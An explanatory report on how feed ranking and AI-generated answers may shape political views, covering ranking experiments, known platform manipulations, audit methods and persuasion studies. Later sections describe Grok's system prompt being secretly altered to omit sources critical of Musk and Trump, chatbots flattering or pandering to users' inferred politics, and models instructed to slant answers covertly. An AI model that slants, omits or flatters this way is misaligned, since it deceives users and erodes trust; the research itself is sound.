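It is less clear whether a company would lose money by making such a change. The early version of the paper reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

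### Five alternative rankings for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a larger scale. They invited other researchers to propose ranking systems that might reduce hostility, and a panel of judges helped to choose among the entries. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the results to the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The sample was 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking and the rest received one of five alternatives:

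- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, attacks and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that went against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with political posts that both sides would probably find valuable.
- One added news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings.

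Taken together, the five rankings lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (s.d.). The gap in warmth between the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, as people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The ranking that penalized outrage (0.042 s.d.) and the one that added news (0.044 s.d.) had the largest effects. The other three also showed reductions, but these were too small to distinguish from chance.

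This is modest evidence on its own. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and even if none of the rankings had any effect, ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one apparent effect about 40% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger because all five estimates pointed in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, or news knowledge, even from the ranking that added news. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same rankings might have larger effects if a company used them.

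Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms after the change, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. The increase suggests that X had not perfectly tuned its ranking to keep people scrolling, since outsiders were able to increase the time people spent there.

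Ranking may also change what people believe about one another without changing their own politics. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders write ranking systems, and randomly assigned 2,000 users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a feed that ranked posts by engagement showed 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People with the engagement feed came to see the users around them as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not carry over to other networks,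 but most other experiments did not measure what users believe about one another.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less when we compare the sizes of their results. Stray and colleagues found a reduction in affective polarization of 0.027 s.d. and reported it as an effect. Researchers who paid people to quit Facebook found a reduction of 0.031 s.d. but reported no significant effect, because their plausible range ran from 0.062 down to zero. The two estimates are nearly the same. Feeds probably influence how people feel about the parties by a few hundredths of a standard deviation over several weeks or months, and an experiment must be very large to distinguish that from zero. The X reranking study found larger changes, but after only a week and with a feed designed to affect exactly this feeling.

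The studies disagree mainly about opinions on policy and current events, which moved by 0.12 s.d. on X and not at all in Meta's studies. The best single explanation is that the effect on X came from turning ranking on, while Meta's researchers only turned it off, which had no effect on X either. Ranking that influences people mainly when they first encounter it would explain both results. If so, Meta's experiments can't show that Facebook's ranking had no influence, because most participants had used it for years before the study began.

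The Meta and X experiments also measured different things. Meta's chronological-feed experiment measured how far apart Democrats and Republicans were. If Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a scale of conservatism, and ranking moves everyone up by 5 points, the gap is still 40, so a measure of polarization would show no change even though the whole electorate had moved. This can't be the full explanation, because participants in the experiment on like-minded sources also evaluated the candidates, and there was no effect there either. Another difference is that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are long-held and hard to change, whereas people may base their view of a new criminal case or a foreign leader on last week's news. X's ranking changed opinions on these newer topics but didn't change party loyalty or feelings about the parties.

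Political posts made up 13.5% of what people saw on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram, but nearly half of the chronological feed in the recordings from X. Ranking reduced the share of political posts on Facebook and raised it on X. An experiment that removes ranking on Facebook and one that adds ranking on X therefore test different products, even though both use the term "algorithmic feed".

Facebook's chronological feed may also have had effects that cancelled out. It contained more untrustworthy content and less incivility, and if the first change made people more hostile and the second made them less hostile, the average effect could be zero. The experiments that moved only one kind of post avoid this problem, which may be why two of them found effects on feelings that chronological feeds did not produce.

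The timing of the experiments probably matters too, though it is hard to say how much. In the autumn of 2020 Americans heard about the election everywhere, most had made up their minds, and Meta was running its emergency measures. In the summer of 2023 no general election was under way, and the charges against Trump were new. But people can still be influenced during a campaign, since Piccardi and colleagues found their effects in the middle of one. As Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker wrote in a commentary that Beckwith quotes, "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". Repeating the 2023 experiment on X today wouldn't settle the matter, because X keeps changing its ranking formula and doesn't have to tell researchers if it does so mid-study.

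## Have companies tilted rankings on purpose, and could outsiders tell?

Companies routinely change their rankings on purpose, often without telling users. Showing that a company has done so to help a person or a cause is much harder, because a skewed feed can look the same from outside whatever caused it.

Suppose an audit finds that a platform shows one party's posts to 30% more people than the other party's, though both post equally often. The gap might arise because the platform ranks by predicted engagement and the favoured party's posts draw more replies. Testing this would mean checking whether the gap disappears among posts with the same predicted engagement, but only the company has those predictions. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted a rough version of this test for TikTok by simulating feeds from public data such as like counts.

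A commercial change, such as giving viewing time more weight to sell more advertising, could also produce the gap. Companies usually test such a change on some users first, so the evidence would be a dated record of the test and the figures that persuaded managers to adopt it. Or the company may have introduced a safety rule, such as one that demotes false claims of election fraud, which one party makes more often. Meta made emergency changes of this sort in 2020. An investigator would need the written rule and a sample of the posts it affected to check whether the company treated both parties' false claims alike.

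Finally, someone at the company may have wanted that party to gain. Evidence for this has to show a person's motive. It could be a message, a witness, or a rule with no other plausible purpose, such as one that gives a named account a higher score.

An executive who dislikes a party could choose a safety rule partly because he knows it will hit that party harder, and the code would be the same as if he had adopted the rule in good faith. An accidental tilt can also become a choice once the company knows about it. Twitter's own researchers found that its ranking amplified the right more than the left in most of the countries they studied. Keeping the formula after that was a decision, though a different one from designing it to help the right.

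### What companies are known to have done

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Software classified their friends' posts as positive or negative by the words they contained. For some users, Facebook left out between 10% and 90% of the positive posts each time they opened the feed, and for others it did the same with negative posts. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction.

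The public learned of the experiment in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, but Forbes found that the company had added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. The journal printed an expression of concern. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused, and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had communicated poorly.

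Facebook's experiment is weak evidence that the company can control moods, though people often cite it as proof, because the effect was only one word in a thousand. It is better evidence that a platform can alter feeds in secret, since nobody outside the company noticed for more than two years that it had changed almost 700,000 of them. Facebook was unusual in publishing the results. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms typically don't disclose their experiments.

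Facebook's trending list showed American users popular news topics, and many people assumed that software compiled it. In May 2016 the website Gizmodo reported that contractors edited the list, and that some of them had kept out stories popular with conservatives. One former contractor, a conservative, had kept notes of topics he said his colleagues had passed over. Other former contractors denied doing this deliberately, and Gizmodo found no evidence that managers had ordered it or known of it.

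The chairman of the Senate commerce committee demanded an explanation from Facebook. The company replied that it had found no systematic bias and that its staff had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates, though it couldn't rule out isolated improper actions. Those rates are only partly reassuring, because one night-shift editor's omissions would barely change an average. In August 2016 Facebook dismissed the contractors and left the trending list to software, which within days promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. Facebook dropped the list in 2018.

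TikTok's staff could choose individual videos and push them into people's feeds until they reached a set number of views, a practice they called "heating". Emily Baker-White of Forbes revealed it in January 2023, using internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. According to one document, heated videos made up 1–2% of daily views. TikTok had used heating to court influencers and brands, and some employees had misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people close to them. Unlike advertisements, heated videos carried no label.

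TikTok said it promoted, or "heated", some videos to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said only a few people in the United States could approve this for American users, and that heated videos were about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds. That figure may not cover the same countries or period as the reported 1–2% share of views. If it does, and if TikTok was counting videos and not views, a heated video drew between 500 and 1,000 times as many views as an average one. The reported purpose was mainly commercial, but the same tool could be used to promote a politician.

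Meta did something similar to the earlier example of a platform that halves political posts, but it announced the change. In February 2021 Facebook began testing showing less political content, and it later told users it was giving less weight to how likely they were to comment on or share such posts. Mark Zuckerberg said people didn't want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that, in one of the company's tests, news publishers Facebook rated as high quality lost more views than less trusted outlets. In February 2024 Instagram and Threads, another Meta network, said they would stop recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow unless the user changed a setting. Many people discovered the setting weeks later from screenshots others posted.

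In January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Zuckerberg reversed the policy and said that users were asking for politics again. Critics suspected that he wanted to please Trump. Meta's announcements show what it did and roughly when, and the reasons Meta gave for each change are consistent with a company following its customers. But the announcements can't rule out the critics' explanation, because Zuckerberg himself linked the reversal to the recent elections.

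The reported boost to Elon Musk's posts is the clearest known case of a ranking changed for one person. During the Super Bowl on 12 February 2023, Musk and President Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles, and Biden's post got about three times as many views although Musk had far more followers. Two days later, the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk's cousin had summoned Twitter's engineers in the middle of the night and that about 80 people had worked on increasing Musk's views. According to its sources, the engineers let Musk's posts bypass the filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000. In the earlier example, this multiplier would raise the news report's score from 0.055 to 55, far above the provocation's 0.52.

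Musk said that his engineers had repaired two faults, one of which had stopped up to 95% of his posts from reaching his followers. He later called the Platformer article bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee. He had also posted a picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", force-feeding another labelled "Twitter". Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, take the picture as apparent confirmation of the boost. Several insiders' testimony is good evidence that the boost existed, but outsiders have never seen the code, and nobody has established how long it lasted.

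Outside audits discovered none of these cases. Facebook published its experiment and Meta announced its political settings, while the other three became public because insiders talked to journalists. Still, an audit may well have recorded the effects of a deliberate change that no insider has confirmed, and that change would be missing from any list of documented cases.

### A jump in engagement with Musk's posts

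Graham and Andrejevic suspected that Musk's posts had received another boost in 2024. On 13 July a gunman shot at Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. The researchers collected the views, retweets and likes on posts by Musk and other prominent political accounts, including Tucker Carlson's and Kamala Harris's, between 1 January and 25 October.

To look for a sudden change, they used CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total of how far each day is above or below the average for the whole period. Suppose an account gets 10 million views a day for four days and 20 million a day for the next four. The average is 15 million, so the running total falls by 5 million a day to −20 million, then rises by 5 million a day back to zero. The total is lowest after the fourth day, so the change came between the fourth and fifth days.

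Shuffling the days is one way to judge whether chance could produce such a break. The running total gets as far from zero as 20 in only two of the 70 ways to arrange four low days and four high ones, or about 3%, so chance seems unlikely. But in real engagement data, busy days follow one another during a news story, so shuffling makes chance breaks look rarer than they are.

For Musk, the break came around 13 July. The researchers then compared the rise in his engagement after that date with the rise for other accounts. This method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to remove changes that affected all accounts.

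| Increase after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Other prominent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

Musk's view counts rose to 2.38 times their earlier level. That is about 50% higher than the 1.57 times they would have reached if they had grown at the same rate as everyone else's.

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports the gain as roughly 6.4 million extra views beyond the increase for other accounts. This figure makes the gap look larger than the percentages do, because a big account gains more views than a small one even if both grow at the same rate. With the same 57% increase, an account that starts at 5 million views would gain 2.85 million, and one that starts at 200,000 would gain 114,000. Comparing the raw gains would credit the larger account with a "boost" of more than 2.7 million views.

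A second comparison, of five Republican-leaning and five Democratic-leaning accounts, covered 56,184 posts and showed a break on 14 July. The Republican accounts already had more views, and they gained about 952,300 additional views after that date. Retweets did not differ significantly between the parties, and Iyer reports that the researchers found less compelling evidence of bias in this comparison than for Musk himself. Ten accounts are also a small sample for judging two parties. Graham nonetheless wrote in a 2026 article that the "playing field" had tilted towards right-leaning accounts from that date.

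A test for a break can't show why engagement jumped, because it uses only the daily counts. Those counts could double because an engineer doubled the reach of Musk's posts or because twice as many people wanted to read them. The shooting on 13 July was soon followed by the Republican convention and Biden's withdrawal from the race. Comparing Musk's account with others can correct for a general rise in political interest, but not for a rise in interest in Musk himself, who had just become one of Trump's most famous supporters. Similarly, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports a spike in engagement with Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right German party AfD, after Musk began promoting her. His promotion is enough to explain that spike without any change to the code.

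The ranking system may have contributed to Musk's jump even if nobody touched it, because more likes lead the model to predict more likes, which brings more views. A platform that pushes posts on people who don't care for them should get fewer likes per view. In the table, Musk's likes per view rose by about 20%, which looks like real interest, but other accounts' rose by about 46%. His smaller rise fits an artificial boost, but it also fits an influx of curious newcomers who read his posts without liking them.

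The date is weaker evidence than it seems. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which tracked the reliability of news that people shared on X, reports its sharpest drop for right-leaning outlets on 13–16 July 2024. But the same data contain three swings of similar size for which its researchers could find no outside cause, and people tend to overlook such swings unless they coincide with a famous event. Finding a code change near the date wouldn't settle much either, because Musk said in 2023 that the recommendation algorithm would be updated every 24 to 48 hours. Investigators would need to find out whether any of that week's changes made his posts rank higher.

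Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge most of this. They wrote, in a passage that The Independent quoted, that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift", and said nobody could be sure without access to the company's systems. Their argument that Musk had done it before, and would be likely to do it again for a candidate he was spending over $100 million to elect, is a good reason to investigate. The test estimates when any change happened and how large it was. X's internal record of changes for July 2024 could quickly confirm or refute the suspicion, but X didn't answer questions about the study.

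### Which methods can show an effect, and which can show intent

Condom-Tibau and colleagues distinguish three obstacles for outside researchers: they can't change a platform's systems, can't see the data, and can't know how the systems produce what users see. The methods below mostly get around the first two, but determining whether a company tilted its rankings on purpose runs into the third.

| Method | Can it show an effect? | Can it show intent? |
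|---|---|---|
| Audit with sock puppets | Yes, on what those accounts see | No |
| Data donated by users | Yes, on what the volunteers saw | No |
| Browser extension | Yes, on exposure, and on opinions if it reorders posts | No |
| Published code | Only what the system could do, unless the live settings are included | Sometimes, if a rule singles out a person or group |
| Leaks | Sometimes, if they contain the company's own measurements | Often, but incompletely |
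| Court-ordered documents | Sometimes, for the same reason | Yes, if staff wrote their reasons down |

**Audits.** The German study shows that an audit can detect a skew without establishing its cause. AfD politicians wrote 15.2% of the posts by German politicians on X but accounted for 37.9% of the politicians' posts in the For You feeds it recorded. The Greens wrote 23.3% and accounted for 5.2%. The skew is too large to dismiss, but AfD posts may simply have drawn more likes and retweets, a possibility acknowledged in the study. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) has the same problem with older data, from the feeds of 376 people shortly before Twitter became X. Ranking showed accounts that Musk had interacted with to about four more people per thousand than similar accounts he had ignored. He may have had them promoted, or he may have preferred quarrelsome accounts, which ranking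 rewards anyway.

Audits can get closer to identifying a cause if they are already running when something changes. A sock puppet account doesn't change its behaviour when Musk endorses somebody, so a sudden rise in his posts on its feed must come from the supply of posts or from the ranking system. The ranking system might still be responding to other users' likes rather than to a change the company made.

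**Donated data and browser extensions.** European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and researchers ask volunteers to share theirs. These records cover real people's activity over long periods, including on phones, where browser extensions usually don't work. But the company compiles the records, and a list of videos someone watched doesn't include those the ranking system never showed them. A browser extension records what appears on screen independently of the company, but only as long as the company allows it. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and her colleagues at New York University, whose extension collected the political ads volunteers saw. Facebook said a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, and the commission replied that it did not.

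**Published code.** X's releases show that a company can publish a lot of code without letting anyone check what the company does, even though code would seem to reveal the ranking rules themselves, which the other methods don't show.

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, objected that outsiders could learn little without the model's inputs, its parameters and the data. It added that Twitter was then charging researchers $500,000 a year for data they would need to test the code. The code also included a label for posts written by Musk, alongside labels for Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only for statistics, and quickly deleted them.

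Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the September 2025 version of X's published code, about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision back from the finished feed to its source, ignoring old code that was no longer used. At 13 points, the decisions depended on something outside the published files. The models that predict engagement ran on servers that the release did not cover. The 30 weights that turn those predictions into a score were all set to zero in the files, because X sets the real values elsewhere. Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, could label posts as spam or low quality, but the files contained neither its instructions nor a definition of either term.

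The code did show one deliberate commercial change. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or inactive. X still gave its ranking model data on whether an author was a subscriber, but only someone with access to the model could measure how much that helped subscribers.

Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok could label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for statistics and doesn't affect recommendations, and they found nothing in the release that contradicts this. An optional setting, off by default, would record how many posts of each leaning X served to each user. A company would need a label like this either to tilt its feed or to measure a tilt and correct it.

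Reading source code can also mislead auditors. The 2025 files still contained 36 references to settings from 2023 that the current system never used, and a careless auditor could have reported them as live rules. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which had inspected source code directly.

X replaced this code in January 2026 with a rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not study. The new version lacked the weights, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a reaction from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI. John Thickstun told Engadget that ranking decisions were moving into neural networks that even the company's own engineers don't fully understand. This makes code weaker evidence of intent, because a preference that comes from the choice of training data leaves no trace as clear as a rule an engineer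 writes for one account. A company can also change what a language model treats as low quality by rewording its instructions, much as xAI has edited the instructions of its Grok chatbot.

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that it matches the running system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers had fallen short. The release of 13 August went much further than earlier ones. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes working weights, including 0.5 for a predicted like, 20 for a predicted share by copied link and −234 for a predicted report. He also found the labels that limit a post's visibility, including one for breaches of X's civic integrity rules that can confine a post to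 its author's own page.

The public code shows that X has this power over political posts, but it doesn't list the posts that received the label. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August files, says that X also withheld the trained model, the instructions for its labelling system and several cut-off values, which appear in the files as 9.99. Readers can check that list against the public code, but they can't check whether X runs the code it published, so Musk's offer of outside reviewers matters more than any further release.

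**Leaks and court-ordered documents.** Leaks produced the best evidence in the trending, heating and Musk cases because they came from people who had been present. They are also selective, since a source chooses what to hand over and may have a grievance, as Musk alleged. Journalists can't know what the documents they didn't receive would have added. Few insiders risk leaking, and a small team could keep a change secret more easily than 80 engineers could.

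Courts can order companies to hand over internal records. In October 2024 reporters found that they could read blacked-out passages in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok. According to these passages, TikTok changed its ranking system to show fewer "not attractive subjects" after an internal report that the main feed had too many of them. TikTok said the lawsuit relied on misleading quotations. No audit could have revealed the reason for the change, and few auditors would have thought to look for its effect.

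A court will order a company to hand over internal records only if somebody has grounds to sue or prosecute, as French prosecutors believe they have in their criminal inquiry into X. Even then the records may not be enough, as the plaintiffs in *Murthy* found. Staff who expect a lawsuit may also stop writing their reasons down. An audit can identify a skew on a particular date for a judge or regulator to ask about, though it can't prove intent. A company will find it harder to refuse such a narrow request than a general demand for its secrets.

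## Do AI answers give companies more influence than ranked lists?

An auditor can save a ranked list and check the order of the links and where each one led. An AI answer gives the auditor less to inspect. The software selects the sources, selects which of their points to include and writes the answer in a single step, so the reader sees a few sentences instead of ten headlines.

Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass, and a resident searches for "will the bypass cut traffic". The ten links include two studies that predict a fall in traffic and one that predicts a rise. Someone at the search company who wanted the bypass could push the study predicting a rise down to ninth place, where few people would click it, though a reader who scrolled down would still see its headline. An AI answer could state that studies predict lighter traffic and never mention the study that disagrees. The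 statement would be accurate but incomplete, and readers would have no reason to suspect an omission. The missing study would still be among the links below the answer, so the effect of leaving it out would depend a lot on whether people open them.

Many people who see an AI answer don't click through to other sites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with AI Overviews, the written answers that Google places above its results. They recruited more than 1,000 users for two weeks and gave some of them a browser extension that removed the answers. They report in ProMarket that an AI Overview cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. Links inside the answers drew only about 8% of all clicks, and people who had the answers didn't find their searches any better or easier.

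AI search also gave less varied responses than ordinary search in every category of information, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which compares 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025.

But a chatbot that remembers its users can give two people different answers, whereas Robertson and colleagues found that Google showed Democrats and Republicans much the same news. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT inferred the political leanings of invented people from remarks that never stated them, and changed its answers, even in separate chats. *AI Pandering* (2026), by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, examined the same behavior in ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Two voters who ask about the bypass would not see each other's answers.

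### How many people see AI answers

Google says more than two billion people see AI Overviews. Estimates of how often the answers appear depend on which searches researchers test. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 trending American searches, half of them about sport, over 40 days in March and April 2026. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) uses a research collection of real users' searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) and SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) use the browsing records of American panels.

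| Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| Trending searches, spring 2026 | 13.7% |
| Trending searches worded as questions | 64.7% |
| Trending searches about health | 26.6% |
| Trending searches about politics | 7.5% |
| Research collection of real searches | 51.5% |
| All searches by an American panel, March 2025 | 18% |
| All searches by an American panel, January to April 2026 | over 20% |

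The panel figures are the best guide to what ordinary users see, and the low figure for politics matters more for this question. Google says it holds back on sensitive topics but doesn't publish its criteria, so whether a political question gets a written answer is an undisclosed editorial choice. For now, that choice limits Google's influence.

People also go to chatbots directly. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people across its markets used one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called it their main source. Press Gazette (2026) reports that use did not rise in Britain or the United States. People also ask chatbots about things other than news. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June Pew survey in which about four in ten American adults said they used chatbots to search for information.

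Use of chatbots for news was highest among people extremely interested in news (19%) and those on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), so the people who get news this way are mostly not the undecided voters Epstein worries about.

### Where a company's choices enter

A company chooses the enormous collection of text that its language model first learns from, then trains the model further by rewarding the kinds of answers it prefers. Either stage can produce a political lean that nobody planned. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), most larger models lean slightly to the left. The same overview cites a finding that flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people would, and that users trust these chatbots more. A company that trains its model on users' approval will tend to get a flattering model, even if it doesn't want one.

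A developer can change a model's behavior more easily by editing its system prompt than by retraining it. The system prompt is hidden text that the developer places ahead of every user's message. The developer might use it to instruct the model to be brief or to avoid medical advice. Editing it takes a few minutes, and the change applies to everyone at once.

When the model searches the web before answering, the company also controls where it looks. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. This could be an improvement, since the cited sites scored higher for credibility (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). *The Rise of AI Search* reports the opposite, but with a cruder measure of credibility and older data. Of 98,020 separate claims in the answers, the cited pages contradicted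 or disagreed about 4.1% and didn't mention another 7.0%.

### The changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok answers questions inside X, and changes to its instructions became public several times in 2025. In February, users noticed that it was leaving out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that described either man as spreading misinformation, and that xAI undid the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*.

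In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed Grok's instructions again, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" (The Decoder, 2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The published prompts told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". At the time, xAI and Anthropic were among the very few large AI companies that had made their system prompts public, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

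In July Grok posted racist and antisemitic material after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims, and xAI reversed that change too.

The February change is the documented case closest to covert political influence through an AI answer, because it instructed the model to leave out sources that embarrassed the company's owner and the president he supported. Outsiders have only xAI's word that one employee acted alone. Users caught the changes because the results were so odd. They probably wouldn't have noticed an instruction to mention a policy's drawbacks before its benefits, since every answer would have looked normal. Publishing the system prompt would expose such an instruction only if the published text were the one in use, and it would reveal nothing about training.

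### Models that researchers told to take a side

Most experiments on slanted answers test what a company could do if it tried. Robert Epstein began this work before chatbots were common. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans, which again used the Australian candidates Gillard and Abbott. Some participants saw a box above the search results that said, for instance, "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." Others asked an imitation of Alexa questions and heard a reply.

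Answer boxes shifted voting preferences by up to 38.6%, one spoken answer by more than 40%, and several answers with the same slant by more than 65%. People who saw a box also spent less time searching and clicked less. Almost nobody noticed the bias when it was disguised, and the shifts were still large. Like the figures for reordered links, these percentages are roughly twice the share of people who changed sides, and the participants barely knew the candidates.

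*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing an answer with a list. Each of the 2,004 participants saw an imitation results page about a disputed health topic, with either no AI summary or one that stressed benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes toward the side they stressed by 0.25 and 0.27 s.d., enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Summaries about harms also lowered support for related policies by 0.23 s.d., while those about benefits hardly affected it. Summaries about harms changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. The experiment didn't compare a slanted list with a slanted summary, so it doesn't show which has more influence.

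A company could slant an answer just by choosing its sources. In a pre-registered experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI search tool that gave them information either for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The tool also either flattered them or kept a neutral tone. The slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting resisted both.

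Syracuse University hosts a chatbot with the same design, in which each side has its own collection of documents and people chat for three to five exchanges. The model can slant its answers without lying or even arguing if all its documents favor one side. Surprisingly, people in the August experiment who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the slant. Xu, Dash and colleagues found the reverse for several outcomes, so distrust of AI may not protect people from it.

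*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that people's views can shift without their noticing. In the study, 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while a model suggested words that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Most participants didn't realise that the suggestions were biased. Their views moved about half a point on a five-point scale, even when they didn't accept the suggested text (Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift (*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts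 Human Opinions*).

Fisher and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with chatbots. PsyPost reports that participants didn't know their chatbot might be biased. They discussed obscure subjects that few had settled opinions about, such as covenant marriage, and moved towards the chatbot's side. They also divided up an imaginary public budget more as the chatbot would have, even when its bias ran against their own party. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that recognising a chatbot's bias did little to reduce its influence.

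Two much larger studies from 2025 tested open persuasion. In one, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*), people chatted with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates in a real election. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar chats moved opposing voters by around 10 points in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). The smaller effect in the US fits Epstein's results from India, because Americans had much firmer opinions of their candidates.

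For a study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These are gains over a model without the training or instructions, and they don't measure how many people changed their minds. Personalising the arguments or using a bigger model mattered less. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

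These two studies provide the least evidence about covert influence, because a chatbot that argues for Harris does so openly. But the largest effects came from training and instructions, which the company controls and users can't see. A selection of facts also seems to persuade better than any psychological trick.

### When nobody asks for a slant

Few experiments have tested ordinary AI answers, and only these can show how companies' products already affect opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's version. Others read one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been told only to act as a historian and teacher. The rest read GPT-4o versions deliberately slanted liberal or conservative.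 All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then rated their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 s.d. |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 s.d. |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 s.d. |

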